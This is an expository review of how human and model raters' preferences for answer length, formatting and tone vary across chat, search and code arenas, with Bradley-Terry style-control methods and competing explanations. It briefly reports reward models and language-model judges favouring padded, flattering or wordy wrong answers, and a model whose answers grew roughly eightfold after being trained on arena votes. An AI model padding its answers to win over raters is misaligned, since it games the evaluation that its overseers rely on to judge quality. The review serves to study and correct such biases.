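# Why raters' preferences for length, hedging and formatting change direction across tasks and populations

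## What a surface bias is and how its direction is measured

When people or computer programs judge a piece of writing, their verdicts tend to vary with its presentation, including its length, its layout and how certain it sounds. Researchers have studied this most closely in the answers of large language models, because developers use such verdicts to rank and train those models. Studies of chat usually find that the longer answer wins. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The longer answer took 72% of 999 decisive votes, and its share rose from 57% when the two were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. By contrast, Arena, which publishes the results of Copilot Arena, a tool that offers programmers two rival edits to a piece of code, reported that programmers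 who vote there tend to prefer the shorter response, though it added that the quality of the models might account for this.

A *surface feature* is any property of a text's presentation that is measurable without judging its content. Examples are word count, the number of headings, list items or bold phrases, and the number of hedges (wordings that signal uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but"). The *rater* is whoever judges the text, whether a site visitor, a paid annotator, an expert or a model. The *direction*, or sign, of a preference is positive when more of the feature raises the chance that the rater picks the text, and negative when it lowers that chance. A *surface bias* is a preference for or against the feature beyond what the content justifies, so votes alone cannot establish it.

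A *moderator* is a factor, such as the task, the stakes or the rater's expertise, that changes the size or sign of a preference. *Attenuation* means the preference weakens between two settings but keeps its sign, and *reversal* means the sign changes. A correction that deducts a fixed amount for length will be too large where the preference has weakened and will push in the wrong direction where it has reversed.

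Medical statisticians have long made a similar distinction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) calls an interaction quantitative when a treatment helps every subgroup but some more than others, and gives the example of tamoxifen in two types of early breast cancer. It calls an interaction qualitative when a treatment benefits one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. A reversal is defined more strictly, because a preference that disappears has not changed sign. It matches what *Quint*, an article on software for finding patient subgroups, calls a disordinal interaction, in which treatment A works better for some patients and treatment B for others.

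### Reading the direction from votes

Most of the evidence consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two texts and picks one. The standard tool for such data is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every competitor a rating and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap between the two ratings:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(rating of A − rating of B)

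The sigmoid, or logistic function, turns any number into a probability, and a gap of zero gives 50%. *Arenas*, the public sites where users compare two anonymous model answers and vote for one, rank language models in this way. A model that wins votes through length then earns the same credit as one that wins them through accuracy. To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style. LMSYS (2024), the group then running that arena, published the method in August of that year. For a single feature it reads:

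P(A wins) = sigmoid(rating of A − rating of B + γ × Δf)

Here Δf is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and γ (gamma) is a coefficient that analysts estimate jointly with the ratings from the votes. The sign of γ gives the direction of the preference. This procedure is usually called *style control*. Unlike a rating, Δf is specific to each comparison, much as home advantage is specific to each match. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls such quantities dynamic covariates.

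Suppose that two models have equal ratings, γ is 0.2, and one unit of Δf is one standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. An answer with one standard deviation more of the feature than its opponent then has odds of e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, which is about a 55% chance of winning. If γ were −0.2, its chance would be about 45%. If γ is 0.2 and the ratings alone would give model A a 64% chance, an extra standard deviation of the feature in its answer raises that to about 68%.

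The model adds effects on the log-odds scale, so the same γ changes percentages by different amounts depending on the starting point. A γ that moves 50% by five points moves 90% by less than two, which someone looking only at percentages could mistake for a weaker effect. White and Elbourne note that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but never a qualitative one. The sign of a bias is therefore easier to compare across studies than its size, especially since the studies here use different scales. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 520 counts as almost equal and 20 against 40 as far apart. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) instead standardise the raw difference in *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of about 137,000 votes from the French government's arena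 Compar:IA. They warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with the earlier ones.

Leaving out the ratings also changes γ, because the coefficient then reflects differences between models. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues ignored which model had written the answer, and with 11.0% higher odds when they accounted for it. A raw win rate reflects even more factors. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the time, but Huang and colleagues found a length coefficient of only 0.17 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37) when they estimated it alongside the ratings and three formatting features, using the votes without web search. That interval includes zero, so the direction of the length effect is uncertain, although a second round put the coefficient clearly above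 zero, at 0.39. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one rating, produces the wrong odds when two versions or sizes of the same model are compared, though correcting for this changes the ranking little.

Two kinds of rater are models. A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to score answers, usually to train another model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) write a reward model's preferences in Bradley-Terry form, with the scores of two answers in place of the ratings. A *language-model judge* is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers.

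*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures the direction and size of a judge's length bias by subtracting its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer from its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the longer one. If a hypothetical judge agreed with people 80% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 60% when they chose the shorter, its length bias would be +20 points, in favor of longer answers. The measure treats the human choice as correct, so it doesn't detect a bias that the judge shares with people.

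### How pooling can hide a reversal

An average over many votes has a direction even when the groups inside it disagree. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Task | Votes | Longer answer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Code editing | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

An analyst who had only the bottom row would report a mild preference for length, the same size as in the worked example above, but neither group of voters has that preference. The pooled figure also depends on how many votes come from each task. With 600 explanation votes and 400 editing votes at the same rates, the longer answer would win exactly half the time, and the site would appear to have no preference. With 200 explanation votes and 800 editing votes, it would win 40% of the time, so the pooled preference would change sign even though no voter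 had changed their mind. Estimating a separate γ for each task shows the disagreement.

In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found almost no association between code blocks and winning across all tasks. Within coding requests, one standard deviation more code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning, but within writing requests it went with 6.1% lower odds. They call the split exploratory because it relies on keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) gives a clearer example of effects in opposite directions, from a reward model that scores computer code. Adding a lone comment to correct code lowered the score by 0.227, while adding fuller documentation raised it by 0.083. Both edits add text, so no single slope for length can describe the response. After a correction for character count with one slope, every effect remained,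 and the bonus for documentation grew to 0.620.

Preferences for length can also vary between people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants, comparing only answers to the same prompt, and found stable differences in how much weight participants gave to length. Some participants may have preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, but differences in weight alone do not establish this. A single coefficient for the whole population would not reveal such a split, because it could be the same whether all raters mildly preferred longer answers or some strongly preferred them while others preferred shorter ones.

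White and Elbourne caution that splitting the data often leaves subgroups too small to give firm answers, and that testing many subgroups produces more false positives. In the invented table, 70 wins in 200 editing votes give a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 42%, which is entirely below half. Seven wins in 20 are also 35%, but the interval would run from about 15% to 59%. Because that range includes 50%, the result would be weak evidence of a reversal.

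### Preference, bias and quality

A positive γ means that raters chose answers with more of the feature more often than the ratings alone would predict. It doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, but they add that a longer answer may also be more complete. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer longer and may also make it better. In RSI Arena, the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. One had a median answer length of 473 characters, and 21% of its answers were under 150 characters. Huang and colleagues interpret the votes as a preference for complete and detailed answers, which is reasonable because voters had asked their own questions and sometimes received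 only a sentence in reply.

There is also evidence for the opposite reading. In comparisons of clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, even where their quality on safety-critical points was no higher. This finding needs a measure of quality that does not come from the votes, because a rater who rewards padding and one who rewards thoroughness can produce the same γ.

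Researchers therefore have to state what an unbiased rater would do, and their standards differ. Requiring indifference to length is a poor standard because it would penalise a rater for noticing that a short answer left something out. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower standard for reward models, under which length should not affect the score when correctness is held fixed, so that a wrong answer never beats a right one just by being wordier. The test uses a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead count a reward model or judge as miscalibrated when it departs from the human majority's choice. A model that preferred a wordy wrong answer could meet their standard, if most people preferred it too, but would fail the one in *One Bias After Another*.

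Even a justified preference can lead to errors when a rater applies it too widely. Detail improves an answer when it is true, but Zou and colleagues found that models judging answers to questions about images also gave credit for detail that the image contradicted. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's judgments were 59.0 percentage points more accurate when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one. The gap was still 44.6 points after the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers, so length accounted for some of it, but most came from detail itself. Conversely, a correction that removes all credit for length may also remove credit for completeness. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 66% of practising lawyers' preference for the intended better draft was associated with length, but they declined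 to call this bias because careful legal work may need the extra words.

### What an association can show, and what a manipulation can

Votes on naturally occurring answers can show that a feature correlates with preference, how strongly, and whether the correlation differs between tasks. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as asking what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. The regression can show this only if nothing left out of it affects both style and preference, and correctness plainly could affect both. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating presentation from quality requires an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed.

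Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how much the choice of method can matter. The simple way to measure a reward model's length bias is to subtract its average score for short answers from its average score for long ones. If the long answers also contain fewer spelling mistakes, the result includes the effect of spelling. The researchers instead had a language model rewrite each answer to change only one attribute, and compared the scores. But the rewriting model also corrected typos it should have left alone. So they had it rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute, then compared the scores of the two rewrites, both of which had their typos fixed. The effects of these unintended changes cancel on average, provided that they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the attribute's effect on the score.

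Reber and colleagues checked this on film reviews, planting typos only in reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both produced a spurious effect, which grew with the number of typos, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite, and they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple method. This claim is limited to the models they tested and concerns the size of the effect more than its sign.

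Manipulated pairs have problems too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to exaggerate five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In their example of a lengthened answer, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains padding, but also a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. A rater who prefers the longer version may be responding to the added facts. Averages over features also need careful reading. Across the five, human choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), although in natural training pairs annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. These results are compatible because the average covers four features besides lists, and on lists people and reward models mostly agreed in the manipulated pairs too.

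Reber and colleagues note that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it. An experiment that pads short answers therefore does not show how raters would respond to trimmed versions of long ones.

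## Theories of why the same feature can help or hurt

Raters may respond to an answer's length because a longer answer can tell them more (information content), take more effort to read (reading effort), look more thorough than it is (signalling), or ignore a request for something short (task norms). Most of these accounts also apply to layout and tone. In their simplest forms, the accounts based on information content and signalling predict that a preference fades to nothing, while those based on reading effort and task norms predict that it can reverse.

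### Information content

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that raters respond to what length brings with it. They write the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as a rater e perceives it, as a sum of two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is *desirability*, the probability that the rater will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and is defined to be independent of length. H is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. The rater prefers the answer with the higher Q.

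The test used 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. The first comparisons varied desirability while keeping information mass about constant. Answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of broad, unrelated details all won far less than half the time against ordinary ones. Three copies of an ordinary answer pasted together, which added length but no new information, also lost more often than they won. The next comparisons varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. In a separate study with 25 people from the technology industry, detailed answers won 62% of comparisons with ordinary ones, and concise answers won 11%.

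The pasted text is good evidence that raters don't favor length for its own sake, although a rater might reject such a strange document for other reasons. The decomposition is less useful for predicting a reversal, because if information mass rises with length and desirability doesn't depend on length, more length can never hurt. But when Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write to set lengths, the win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, while entropy kept rising. They suggest that excessive length reduces desirability, for instance by making an answer less consistent. That is plausible, but it contradicts the assumption that desirability doesn't depend on length. It also means the account can fit any result, unless someone measures desirability separately from the votes.

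The formula also assumes that its terms should be added. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) starts from the finding that people who judge a bundle of information tend to average its parts, so mildly favourable material lowers the rating of highly favourable material. *Top 10 reasons* reports the same pattern for the reasons in a persuasive message. Suppose an answer makes one point worth 9 and the writer adds another worth 5. The sum rises from 9 to 14, but the average falls from 9 to 7.

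Whether people add or average can depend on how they are asked. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, had law professors judge candidates for faculty posts. Adding middle-tier publications to a CV with a higher-tier one lowered its rating when the professors saw it alone, but raised it when they saw it beside another CV. The task, the stakes and the raters' expertise were the same in both cases. If this carries over to model answers, raters will favour extra material when comparing answers side by side that they would mark down when scoring one answer at a time.

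### Reading cost

Relevance theory, an account of how people interpret communication, considers the effort that the information account leaves out. Wilson (2004), in *Relevance theory*, says that an input is more relevant the more it changes what a person knows or can conclude, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) turns this into a formula in which speakers favour messages whose utility is high after subtracting a penalty for length, obscurity and complexity. Extra words should therefore help a rater as long as their expected value exceeds the effort of reading them.

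Suppose, using invented numbers, that the effort of reading subtracts 2 units per 100 words from an answer's value to a rater. If extra text adds 3 units per 100 words, making the answer 300 words longer raises its value by 3 units, and the rater prefers the longer version. If the extra text adds only 1 unit per 100 words, the same increase in length lowers the value by 3 units, and the same rater prefers the shorter version.

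Each additional passage usually adds less value as an answer gets longer. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, that value falls by one unit every 100 words, and reading takes one of the two readers twice as much effort as the other.

| Length in words | Value of the last 100 words | Total value | Net value at a cost of 2 | Net value at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
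| 200 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 14 | 6 | −2 |
| 500 | 1 | 15 | 5 | −5 |

Given a choice between 200 and 400 words, a reader with more time or skill prefers 400, and a reader with less prefers 200. The reading-effort account therefore predicts that preference first rises with length and then falls, as in Hu and colleagues' length experiment, and that it peaks at a shorter length for readers with less time or skill. A model judge doesn't spend effort the way a person does, so this account gives no reason to expect the judge's preference to start falling at the same length.

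The position of the peak also depends on how readers weigh value against effort. Information foraging theory, which *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) applies to chatbots, holds that people seek the most information value per unit of effort. In the table, that ratio is highest at 100 words for both readers. Readers may also save effort by stopping early. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) proposes a model in which attention declines down the page and readers stop once they have enough. Padding would then hurt such readers at the start of a response but not at the end, because they would already have stopped reading.

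One comparison from TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems, fits this account better than the information account. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), assessors compared reports from two systems on 17 topics and preferred the system that covered fewer of the required points on 13 of them. Its reports were shorter, averaging 805 words against 951, and had a lower reading level, grade 15.7 against 22.2 on a standard formula. But the other system's reports also had much longer sentences and cited more references, so the word count itself may have mattered little.

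Studies of comprehension also suggest that the reading effort per word varies. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that a confused student then showed understanding, though the tutor may have written more when the problem was harder. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that in conversations about finance, longer answers went with fewer requests for clarification when information density was low, but more when it was high. The simple example above would predict the opposite, since dense text should benefit more from added length. Dense text may take more effort per word to read, but that doesn't explain why the study also found that length went with more misunderstanding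 among answers that a formula rated easy to read.

### Signalling

A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct may judge it by features that usually accompany correctness, such as length, tidy structure and a confident tone. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe readers who follow a rule of thumb that long messages are stronger. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people apparently using such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. They add that differences in argument quality often become apparent only when someone examines the content carefully. Raters should therefore rely less on surface features as they become more able or more willing to check the content.

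A simple formula shows when weakening becomes reversal. Let c be the weight that a rater gives to checking, from 0 to 1:

judged quality = (1 − c) × quality suggested by the feature + c × quality found by checking

Suppose a long answer looks like an 8 and a short one like a 5, and the rater's score gives weight c to what checking shows and 1 − c to the first impression. If checking shows that both deserve a 6, the long answer's lead is 3 × (1 − c), which shrinks to zero as c rises to 1. If the long answer deserves only a 4 and the short one still deserves a 6, the lead is 3 − 5c, and the rater prefers the short answer once c passes 0.6. Checking therefore weakens the preference for length, but reverses it only if length made the worse answer look better.

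According to the summary of earlier persuasion research in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, more arguments seem to help when people have little involvement in an issue, while under high involvement the effect depends on how good the arguments are. The paper's own experiment raised involvement by letting students vote on their final examination questions, and compared nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant main effect.

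Zilinskas and colleagues use "signalling" in a different sense in their analysis of the French arena. In educational psychology, signals are headings, bold type and similar cues that show how a text is organised. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which such cues improved learning on average and reduced learners' reported mental effort. Bold text used as a cue of this kind makes reading easier, so a preference for it need not be an error.

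The French team suggest that cues matter most when voters have little else to go on. This could explain why bold text is less strongly associated with winning in conversations of several turns, where voters have also seen how each model responds to corrections. The team acknowledge that this prediction does not come from the literature on learning. The meta-analysis found no sign that the effect of cues depended on learners' prior knowledge, the closest factor it examined. Users also decide whether to continue a conversation, so votes cast after one turn may differ in other ways from votes cast after several. If the team are right, varying only the presentation, as in the experiment they call for, should change more choices after one turn than after several.

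How much readers check depends in turn on how much effort checking takes. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who have limited attention and must decide whose papers to verify. As writing becomes easier, they verify a shrinking middle band of authors, ignoring those with weaker reputations and leaving those with stronger ones unchecked. If AI makes checking easier fast enough, readers go back to verifying every paper. The model concerns reputation, but it suggests that length might lose its value as a signal of the work behind a text once anyone can produce a long one with almost no effort.

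### Task norms

Some requests imply how long an answer should be or how it should be laid out. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) distinguish *length-sensitive* prompts, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", from *length-neutral* ones, such as "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" Users want a fuller answer to the first kind and a direct answer to the second. If an analyst can tell from the wording which kind a prompt is, they can predict the direction of raters' length preference before seeing any answers.

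Bu and colleagues, however, sorted their examples by outcome. They labelled a pair "length-neutral" if the shorter answer had won and "length-sensitive" otherwise. These labels cannot predict whether raters will prefer a shorter or longer answer, because they were based on the raters' choices. Testing the theory requires classifying examples without using the votes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) offers a way to do this by defining prompts that call for brevity in terms of a minimal sufficient answer.

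Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, derived scores for prompts from 115,396 Arena votes and held out another 12,921 to test their model's predictions. On an average prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, with judged accuracy and other measured features held fixed. When one of the prompt scores was one standard deviation higher, the longer answer won 66% of the time, so the preference for length grew stronger but did not reverse.

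Preferences changed direction more often between users. By the model's estimate, 9% of users prefer shorter answers and 42% prefer answers without a table, although a user with average tastes slightly prefers a table. Fradkin and colleagues calculated these shares from a bell curve fitted to all the votes and did not estimate any individual's tastes. They note that the spread may also include changes in one person's preferences from vote to vote. Some apparent norms of a task may therefore reflect personal taste.

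### Predictions and conflicts

Experiments that pad or truncate answers can separate some of these accounts. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language-model judges, points out that a rater who cares only about length and one who cares only about quality will both prefer a complete answer to a truncated one. Only padding separates them, because the length-focused rater will prefer the padded answer, while the quality-focused rater will be indifferent or prefer the original. Padding does not separate concern for quality from reading effort, since both give a rater reason to mark filler down. Adding true but unneeded detail would be a more informative test, because it increases information mass but also takes effort to read.

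The table below applies the four accounts to length. Most entries are inferences from the accounts rather than predictions their authors made.

| Change of setting | Information content | Reading cost | Signalling | Task norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: from an open explanation to a question with a one-line answer | Weaker, near zero once nothing useful remains to add | Negative, because more words bring effort and little value | Weaker if the answer is easy to check | Negative |
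| Stakes: from low to high | Stronger for relevant detail | More positive for useful detail, still negative for padding | Weaker, because raters check more | Unchanged unless high-stakes work has its own conventions |
| Rater: from novice to expert | Weaker, because experts already know some of the content | Either way: less to learn, but less effort per word | Weaker, and negative where length had misled novices | Follows the conventions of the profession |

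The accounts conflict most clearly over stakes. When a missing detail could do harm, the information-content and reading-effort accounts both predict that raters will favour a thorough answer more, whereas the signalling account predicts that its length will persuade them less. Both effects could occur at once, with raters valuing useful detail more and padding less. An average over the two kinds of text might then show no change. An experiment on stakes therefore has to vary the usefulness of the extra words as well as their number.

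If expert raters still favour long answers, signalling alone is unlikely to explain it, but task norms could. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may be an example. Signalling also wouldn't predict a preference for short answers to simple questions, unless the longer answers proved worse when checked. That preference could come from either reading cost or a task norm. Giving raters more time would help distinguish the two, because it should weaken a preference based on reading effort but not one based on convention.

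Sometimes two accounts fit the same result equally well. Fradkin and colleagues found that voters penalised inaccuracy less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. A one-standard-deviation rise in a prompt's score for this tendency multiplied the penalty for an inaccurate answer by 0.58. Perhaps voters relied on presentation because they were checking less, as the signalling account suggests. Or perhaps these prompts were open-ended requests with fewer facts to get wrong, for which a full, structured answer was the norm.

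## Length in arena votes: chat, search and code editing

If the task determines whether people prefer longer or shorter responses, that preference should differ between sites where people vote in the same way on different kinds of work. Three arenas nearly allow this comparison. People vote on general conversation in Chatbot Arena, on answers models wrote using web search in Search Arena, and on code inside their own editor in Copilot Arena. In all three, voters bring their own requests or code, and analysts fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Voters prefer longer responses in chat and search, though in search the preference is weaker for factual questions. They may prefer shorter code edits, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

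### General chat

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena and reported the first style coefficients. When length was the only style feature in the regression, its coefficient was 0.267. Adding headers, lists and bold text lowered it only to 0.249. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added to the formatting features, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. Adjusting for style moved one small model from sixth place to eighteenth.

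*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with emoji and tone as extra features. The results for length and formatting were close to those of the year before.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Chance of winning with one unit more, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
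| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

The last column converts the 2025 coefficients into win rates for two models with equal ratings whose answers are otherwise alike in style. The length measure is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, which is one third when one answer is twice as long as the other. Analysts standardise this ratio so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the comparisons on the site. If the standard deviation were one third, an answer twice as long as the other would be one unit ahead and win about 56% of the time. If it were one sixth, the same answer would be two units ahead and win about 62% of the time. The coefficient therefore doesn't translate into a fixed advantage per word.

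The tone coefficients were small. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, with coefficients of 0.0285 for very positive, 0.0146 for positive, −0.0258 for neutral, −0.0428 for negative and −0.0034 for very negative. The emoji coefficient was −0.0039. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the coefficient for very positive answers rose to 0.0419, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

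Raters generally preferred cheerful answers, but in the raw win rates, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. If so, the task reversed the usual preference, but they did not analyse such requests separately.

Both sets of coefficients pool every kind of request on the site, and the mix of requests has since changed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. These votes come more often from longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following, and that difference alone could shift the pooled length coefficient.

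More recent analyses of other chat sites also found positive length coefficients. Zilinskas and colleagues found one in the French arena, and Huang and colleagues found one in the second round of RSI Arena (95% interval 0.24 to 0.56). RSI Arena counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, so votes cast at a glance cannot fully explain the preference for longer answers.

One model in RSI Arena shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. Between the two rounds, the AI agent that had trained the model used the first round's votes to train it further, and the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its rating, adjusted for length and formatting, rose from 207 points below a fixed reference model to 35 points below. The longer answers may have been better, or the adjustment, which assumes a straight-line effect, may have missed part of the effect that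 such a large change in length had on votes.

### Search

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models that could search the web, between March 18 and May 8, 2025. Using Chatbot Arena's method, they found a length coefficient of 0.334, which means that when two models are equally rated, an answer one unit longer has about a 58% chance of winning.

They also sorted the requests by what the user wanted. Factual lookups, which ask for a specific piece of information, made up 19.3% of them. The length coefficient for these requests was 0.156, less than half the overall figure, which corresponds to about a 54% chance of winning. This was the smallest coefficient of any category but still statistically significant, so the preference for length is weaker in factual lookups but does not reverse.

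Miroyan and colleagues take the difference to suggest that users want less verbose answers to factual lookups than to other queries. Longer answers still had the advantage on lookups, so this is true only in a relative sense. The overall figure of 0.334 includes lookups, so the gap between lookups (0.156) and other requests is probably somewhat larger than the difference between these two figures.

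However, the analysis measures relative differences in length, which could exaggerate the contrast. Answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis and 423 for creative writing. Doubling an average answer counts the same in each category, but it adds 168 words to a lookup and 423 to creative writing. If voters respond to the number of extra words, the coefficient would be lower for lookups even if their taste for length were the same across tasks.

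The information-content account predicts that the preference for longer answers weakens when a question leaves little to add, and the signalling account predicts the same when answers are easy to check. The accounts based on reading effort and task norms predicted that voters would prefer shorter answers when one line is enough. Search Arena is a weak test of that prediction, because an average answer length of 168 words suggests that voters seldom had the chance to choose a one-line answer over a paragraph.

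Arena's public account of the results claims more than the study does. In *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu write that "verbosity builds confidence", especially on complex topics. The votes record which answer people chose but not how confident they felt, and the study describes its analysis as purely correlational.

The results for citations give some reason to doubt that voters checked what they read. Answers that cited more sources were more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. In a sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to test whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Longer answers have room for more citations, which may account for part of their advantage.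 But some of the extra length may have been useful, which this test did not measure.

In August 2025, Arena reported that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. It stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it studied these effects, but it did not publish the coefficients behind the decision. The published length coefficient is higher for search (0.334) than for chat (0.238), but this doesn't show that search users care more about length, because each coefficient is scaled by its own site's standard deviation.

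### Code edits and completions

Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, collects votes on two tasks. For a *completion*, the extension offers two continuations of the code when the programmer pauses, and the programmer accepts one with a keystroke or keeps typing. For an *edit*, the programmer highlights code and types an instruction, typically about 34 characters long. The extension shows two proposed changes side by side with the original.

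Arena reported a preference for shorter responses in code edits, based on just over 3,000 votes across six models, each with at least 1,000 votes. The analysts compared each model's response length with its performance and noticed that models with shorter responses tended to be preferred. They gave no coefficient and warned that the pattern might reflect the quality of the models.

That warning is serious because with only six models, one strong model that writes tersely, or one weak one that writes too much, could produce the whole pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clear winner, and Llama 3.1 405B lost most of its comparisons with each of the other models, so the models differed greatly in quality.

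Comparing the average lengths of models' edits can suggest that voters prefer short edits even when extra length helps. As an invented example, suppose that model X writes edits of about 40 tokens, model Y writes edits of about 80, and X wins 70% of their comparisons because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose also that X wins 75% of the time when its edit is longer than usual for X, and 65% when it is shorter. Extra length then helps X, even though the model with the shorter average wins more often. To detect this, an analyst has to measure the difference in length for every pair of edits, as style control does.

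*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the later paper on the platform, estimated how length affected votes on code completions. It analysed 11,604 votes by 1,642 users on ten models, adding the differences in length and response time to the Bradley-Terry model. The length coefficient was 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), meaning that programmers tended to accept the longer completion. Because editing is a different task, this result neither supports nor refutes the finding on edits.

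In the code completion votes, users chose the first suggestion 86% of the time. Because the extension put the models in random order, this habit favours neither long nor short completions, but it probably reduces the length coefficient. The votes also cover only cases in which a programmer accepted one of the suggestions. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions to obtain 11,604 votes.

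In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared code completions, code edits and conversations about code, with about 500 votes on each. A language model judged which response in each pair better met each criterion on a list, and a regression estimated how much weight voters gave each criterion. They report that people preferred shorter explanations of code in the conversations, which came from Chatbot Arena. If so, the length preference in chat may reverse for some coding requests. However, the criterion was a model's judgment of the explanation's quality, not a word count, and a response with less explanation might also contain more code.

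Mittal and colleagues found that people cared more than automated judges did about whether code edits were explicit and clear. In their example, the developer chose the version with more comments. Comments and explicit steps usually add text, so this finding suggests that people don't simply prefer short edits.

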